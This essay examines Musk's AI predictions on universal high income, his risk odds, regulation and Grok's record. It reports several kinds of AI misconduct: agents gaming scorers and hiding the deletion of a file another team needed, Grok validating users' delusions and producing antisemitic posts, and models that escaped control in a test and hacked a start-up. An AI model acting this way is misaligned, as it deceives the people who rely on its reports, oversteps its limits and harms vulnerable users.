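With costs at 60%, no capture rate below 27.5% can fund the payment, however capable AI becomes. The 33% rate could still fund it, but only if AI's owners received 83% of national income. That would leave at most 17% for wages, compared with about half in the US today. A payment of 11% of GDP would then replace only about a third of the income share that workers had lost.

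A payment worth half of GDP sounds more like what Musk has in mind. At late-2025 values, it would give a family of four about $181,000 a year. If AI income alone funded it, the government would have to capture AI income worth at least half of GDP after costs, even if AI earned everything. If costs took 60% of that income, even full public ownership would yield only 40% of GDP. The limit is less strict in practice, because one firm's costs are another firm's income, and a government can tax chip makers and power companies too. But all levels of US government together now collect only about a quarter of GDP in tax, and most of that already pays for other things.

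Growth would make Musk's universal high income easier to fund. If AI made the economy ten times larger with the same population, 11% of GDP would be about $100,000 per person at today's prices. People could be rich by present standards without anyone having to capture a share as large as half. But they would still be poor compared with the owners of the machines, and competition for land depends on relative wealth.

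### Who would have to agree

Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX sold shares to the public and his net worth passed $1.1 trillion. Divided equally, that would give each American a single payment of about $3,200. A universal high income has to be paid every year, so it needs a lasting claim on what AI companies earn.

The most obvious way to pay for a universal high income is a tax on AI use, such as a charge per token. Growiec and colleagues think this would work at first but become less effective over time. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, software will be plentiful and hardware scarce, so almost all income will go to the owners of computers and robots. They therefore favour taxing capital, or giving everyone a stake in it that they cannot sell, which they call universal basic capital. This stake would grow automatically with the economy, whereas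 legislators would have to keep raising a cash payment, and the people taxed to fund it would have good reason to lobby against them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once backed basic income but now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", as MishTalk quotes him. Norway is a partial precedent because it pays its oil revenue into a public fund. But the Norwegian state already had a strong claim on the oil when it set up the fund, and no government has a comparable claim on AI.

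Countries that import AI would find a universal high income harder to fund. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country whose AI is foreign-owned, such as the United Kingdom using American systems. The profit leaves as a licence fee, which taxes on companies, robots or tokens mostly miss. Only a tax on the revenue where it arises, or on the payment as it crosses the border, captures the money. In the same simulations, if a state promises a universal income with too small a tax base, its debt grows without limit. Musk's federal cheques would go to Americans, about 4% of the world's population, so reaching the "everyone" he describes depends on many other governments solving this funding problem.

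Marinescu, the economist who doubted Musk's timing on automation, also doubts that the winners would pay even at home. Rogelberg quotes her worry that people who benefit from AI will ask afterwards, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Nobody yet knows who the winners will be, so people might still agree to rules as a kind of insurance, which is an argument for making them early. The investor Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism about the technology, accepted the forecast for 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk says very little about the politics of it. In the January interview he predicted "universal high income and social unrest" together, but he attributed the unrest to people's fear of rapid change and did not mention any fight over who pays.

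### Would people stop working?

Reason magazine argues that a universal income would cause the joblessness it is meant to address, because people given unconditional payments work less, and some stop working if the payments are large enough. Growiec and colleagues reviewed the same kind of research and conclude that trials generally find limited effects on work.

One of the largest American trials partly supports both of them. From late 2020, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the money. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be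 in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, which came to $12,000 a year, recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower than the control group's.

That reduction is real but small, and most recipients kept working. The trial can't show what a much larger payment would do. Participants knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs, and nobody can live well on $12,000 a year. Alaska pays its residents a permanent yearly dividend from the state's oil fund. Jones and Marinescu found that it had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars, so it is an even weaker guide to a payment of $45,000.

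In Musk's benign scenario, machines would do everything, so it would not matter if people stopped working. It would matter in the years before that, when the economy would still depend on the work of nurses and electricians and on the taxes they pay. A cheque large enough to count as "high" would be most likely to lead them to quit during those years. Musk has proposed the cheques as a response to unemployment, which means people would receive them before machines can do every job.

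## His odds of a good outcome and his remedies for a bad one

Musk's 2024 comments in Paris about jobs and income all depend on AI turning out well, which he thought "probably 80% likely". That leaves a 20% chance of an outcome that could harm everyone. In 2023 he wanted governments to lower that risk by regulating AI, and in 2024 he wanted developers to lower it by training AI to be truthful.

### What the 80% covers

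The 80% is Musk's probability for the benign scenario. Pringle quotes him as saying that in that scenario "probably none of us will have a job", so his probability for a prosperous world without jobs must be lower than 80%. If "probably" means a 75% chance, it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. He expressed no such doubt about the high income, which he said there "will be" if things go well.

He said little about the other 20%. DailyAI's *Elon Musk says “Probably none of us will have a job”* (2024) took the benign outcome to mean that AI doesn't destroy humanity, which would make the other 20% the chance of extinction. But Musk said in Paris that "all bets are off" in the bad case, which could also describe a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, or mass unemployment with nothing to replace wages.

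Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Musk's 80% forecast for the benign scenario will score (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if that scenario happens and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

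Nobody can score Musk's forecast yet, because in Paris he gave no date and no test for "benign". Superintelligence would also arrive only once, and a single result would reveal little about his judgement. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail one time in five, so it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

### His other odds

Musk has discussed the odds many times, but he has not always described the same event.

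| Date | Occasion | Outcome | His odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | VivaTech | Positive | "Most likely" |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, California | AI ends humanity | 10% to 20% |
| May 2024 | VivaTech, by video | Benign scenario | About 80% |
| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | 10% to 20% |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Annihilation | 20% |
| July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | Good for humanity | "Most likely" |
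| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Killer robots end humanity | Did not dispute 10% to 20% |
| September 2026 | Private remark, reported by Ted Cruz | AI destroys humanity | 10% to 20% |
| September 2026 | Interview with China Media Group | Good, or bad | About 90%, or 10% |
| December 2026 | Interview with Tablet magazine | AI destroys humanity | Not zero |

Some of these entries are better sourced than others. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes the Riyadh figure directly and notes that xAI was then in talks to raise money at a value of about $40 billion. The Cruz figure is second-hand. *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* (Guénet, 2026) reports that the Texas senator disclosed it on television on 9 September, and Musk may have told him much earlier. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) gives the 90%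 from the interview with China's state broadcaster. The most recent remark, which 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) dates to 1 December, doesn't include a number.

Musk consistently puts the chance of a good outcome from AI at 80% to 90%, and the chance of a bad one at 10% to 20%. These figures have hardly moved since early 2024, although AI has changed enormously, which suggests they are a rough impression more than an estimate he updates as evidence comes in.

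Musk's odds, an 80% chance of the benign scenario and a 20% chance of annihilation, leave no room for any outcome in between. But because a universal high income would be difficult to pay for, it is easy to imagine a future in which machines take over most of the work, their owners keep most of the income, and everyone survives. Musk's odds either omit that outcome or count it as benign.

By 2026, Musk's good outcome also seemed to include people losing control. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that in the Economist interview he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in about five years and thought people were unlikely to be in charge in ten. He compared the gap between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees. He still thought the most likely result was a great benefit to everyone, with an age of abundance by about 2036 unless something like a nuclear war prevented it. The chimpanzee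 comparison hardly supports his optimism, since chimpanzees are endangered even though few people wish them harm.

When his interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, Musk said yes. But unlike a rocket passenger, AI developers impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Musk responded to that problem by saying he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, so all anyone could do was make a bad outcome less likely.

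AI researchers have tended to give lower odds of disaster. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, between Musk's two Paris appearances. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and the mean was 9%. Musk's 10% to 20% for the end of humanity is two to four times that median. He was not an outlier, though, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Like Musk, about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey is three years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

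### A pause and a referee

In March 2023 Musk was among the first to sign the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It asked AI developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Three months later, at VivaTech, Mollman quotes him as saying, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He had wanted to put his view on the record.

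Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about AI, shared Musk's fear but rejected the pause. He argued that if the research did not happen in the United States, it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called pausing a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that everyone paused, but a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors and leaves the danger almost unchanged, and a voluntary letter doesn't change that incentive.

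Regulation could alter it, at least within one country, by binding every company at once. In Paris, Klender reports, Musk argued that advanced AI is a risk to the public, that anything that puts the public at risk needs a referee, and that "that referee is the regulator". In an April interview with Fox News, quoted by Competition Policy International, he had said that if governments wait until something terrible has happened, "The AI may be in control at that point."

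Musk was less clear about what the referee should enforce. Malay Mail reported that he asked for "strong regulation" but did so "without specifying". He did not ask for a licence, a test that models must pass or a limit on computing power. When his host asked whether regulating Twitter might also be a good idea, he answered with a flat "no", according to Diario de Los Andes.

National rules would not have answered Hinton's objection about China either. Musk came closer to answering it that November at the British government's AI safety summit, where 28 countries including China signed a declaration on the potential for catastrophic harm. Seal (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* that Musk praised the decision to invite China, and said he had discussed AI safety on a visit there and found the country willing to take part. However, the declaration imposed no limits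 on any developer, so developers still had an incentive to race.

Musk probably did not ask for regulation again at VivaTech in 2024. 21CTO's *Elon Musk’s VivaTech Talk* lists a call to regulate large models, but the longer accounts of the session by Pringle and Davies do not mention one. The 21CTO summary also includes a prediction that Neuralink's first implant would happen in 2023, which Musk made at the previous year's session, so its author may have mixed up the two appearances.

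### Truthful AI

The remedy Musk certainly offered in 2024 was for developers to train AI to be truthful rather than "politically correct", Davies reports. He argued that political correctness is often untrue, so developers who train for it are programming AI to lie.

His example was Google's Gemini. Users had asked it three months earlier for pictures of America's founding fathers and of Waffen-SS soldiers, and Musk told the hall that it had produced groups of diverse women. He then imagined a far more powerful system with similar priorities. It might conclude that the best way to avoid misgendering anyone "would be to destroy all humans" (Dixit, 2024, *Elon Musk's 'truth-seeking' AI*). He said that "by far" the safest AI would be "maximally truth-seeking".

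Gemini's pictures were false, and Google stopped it from generating images of people while it fixed the problem. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The developers had applied a reasonable aim too broadly. Musk's misgendering example exaggerates the same kind of mistake, with an AI that pursues one goal and ignores everything else people care about.

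Truthfulness does not prevent that mistake, because an AI's beliefs and its goals are different things. A system could understand the world perfectly, answer every question accurately and still pursue a terrible goal. It would be honest about its plan, and its accurate beliefs would help it carry out the plan.

Musk could reply that people who know about a plan have a chance to stop it, which is the best argument for his remedy. If developers could rely on a model to report its aims and mistakes honestly, they could find dangerous goals before release, and most other safety work would be easier. But this argument requires a model that is honest about itself, while Musk's examples are about whether a model avoids facts that might offend people.

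### Grok's record

Musk said in Paris that xAI's goal was to be "as truth-seeking as possible", so Grok is the obvious test of his remedy. In July 2025 Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, and xAI deleted many of them, Hetzner reported. The company later traced the posts to an update to Grok's instructions, including a line telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk had presented political correctness as the opposite of truth, but making Grok less politically correct did not make it truthful.

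That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. Whatever the cause, a model that looks up its owner's views is not searching for the truth independently.

A study that the Guardian covered in April 2026 bears more directly on truthfulness, because a truthful assistant would question a user's delusions. Researchers posed as people with delusions and found Grok "extremely validating" of what they said, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI firms face competition and safety concerns as testing methods lag*. Grok often added new material, and it told one researcher to drive an iron nail through a mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

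Grok does better on plain factual questions. In *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, Cross (2026) cites results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which Grok 4.7 answered 47% of a set of hard questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%. That rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to get right. So Grok gave wrong answers to about 15% of all the questions and mostly declined to answer the remaining 38%, which is reasonably cautious.

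Grok did very badly on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. The test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, each with variants that Gray Swan ran five times. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, the second-worst result among 20 models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, cheated in 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

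Cheating on a task differs from stating a falsehood, since an agent could break a rule and openly admit it, and a model that never cheats could still get its history wrong. But an agent that games its score and presents the result as finished work misleads the person who relies on it, which matters more for safety than how a model draws the founding fathers. The companies Musk accused in Paris of programming AI to lie had mixed results. OpenAI's newest model cheated least, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model that did worse than Grok 4.7.

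### What Musk and xAI did about regulation

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. A six-month pause by its rivals at the frontier would have given a new company time to hire staff and buy chips. That doesn't show he signed for that reason, since he had been warning about AI for almost a decade. According to 21CTO, he said he started xAI because he did not want to be a bystander. He later gave The Economist the same reasoning, that if nobody can stop AI, it is better to have some influence over it.

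Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation, since the bill would have applied to his own company, xAI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024, three months after the second Paris session, Musk wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

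xAI has since accepted some rules and fought others. In July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. In December 2025 it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which it argued would expose trade secrets and compel speech. That same week xAI (2025) updated its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and stated that it complied with SB 53, California's newer law on frontier AI. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, arguing that the law would force Grok to promote the state's views.

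These positions are more consistent than they look, because Musk and xAI accept rules aimed at preventing catastrophe and resist rules about data, copyright and discrimination. Musk made a similar distinction on stage in 2023, when he wanted a referee for AI but not for Twitter. The distinction is also convenient for xAI, because rules on training data and Grok's answers would affect its product most directly.

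On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'* that Musk's entire reply on X was "Dario is right." Two months earlier Musk had told The Economist that nobody could stop AI, which is compatible with supporting a slowdown because slowing a technology is easier than stopping it. But his reply did not commit xAI to anything, and as in 2023, a slowdown among the leading companies would help xAI, which was trying to catch up.

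He had made a more detailed proposal in the July interview. 赵 reports that under this proposal, leading AI companies would give their rivals a week or two to examine each new model before release, and would meet every week or two to discuss safety. Musk argued that government officials lack the technical knowledge to judge a frontier model, while competitors have that knowledge and a motive to find faults. Competitors would also have a motive to exaggerate the faults, or to go easy on one another to keep governments away, so someone independent would have to settle disputes.

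Another weakness is that the reviews take place just before release, which is too late to prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. The day after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped control during a security test and hacked a start-up, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). A review could still have given OpenAI and Anthropic a week or two to find out how often Grok 4.7 cheats before xAI released it.
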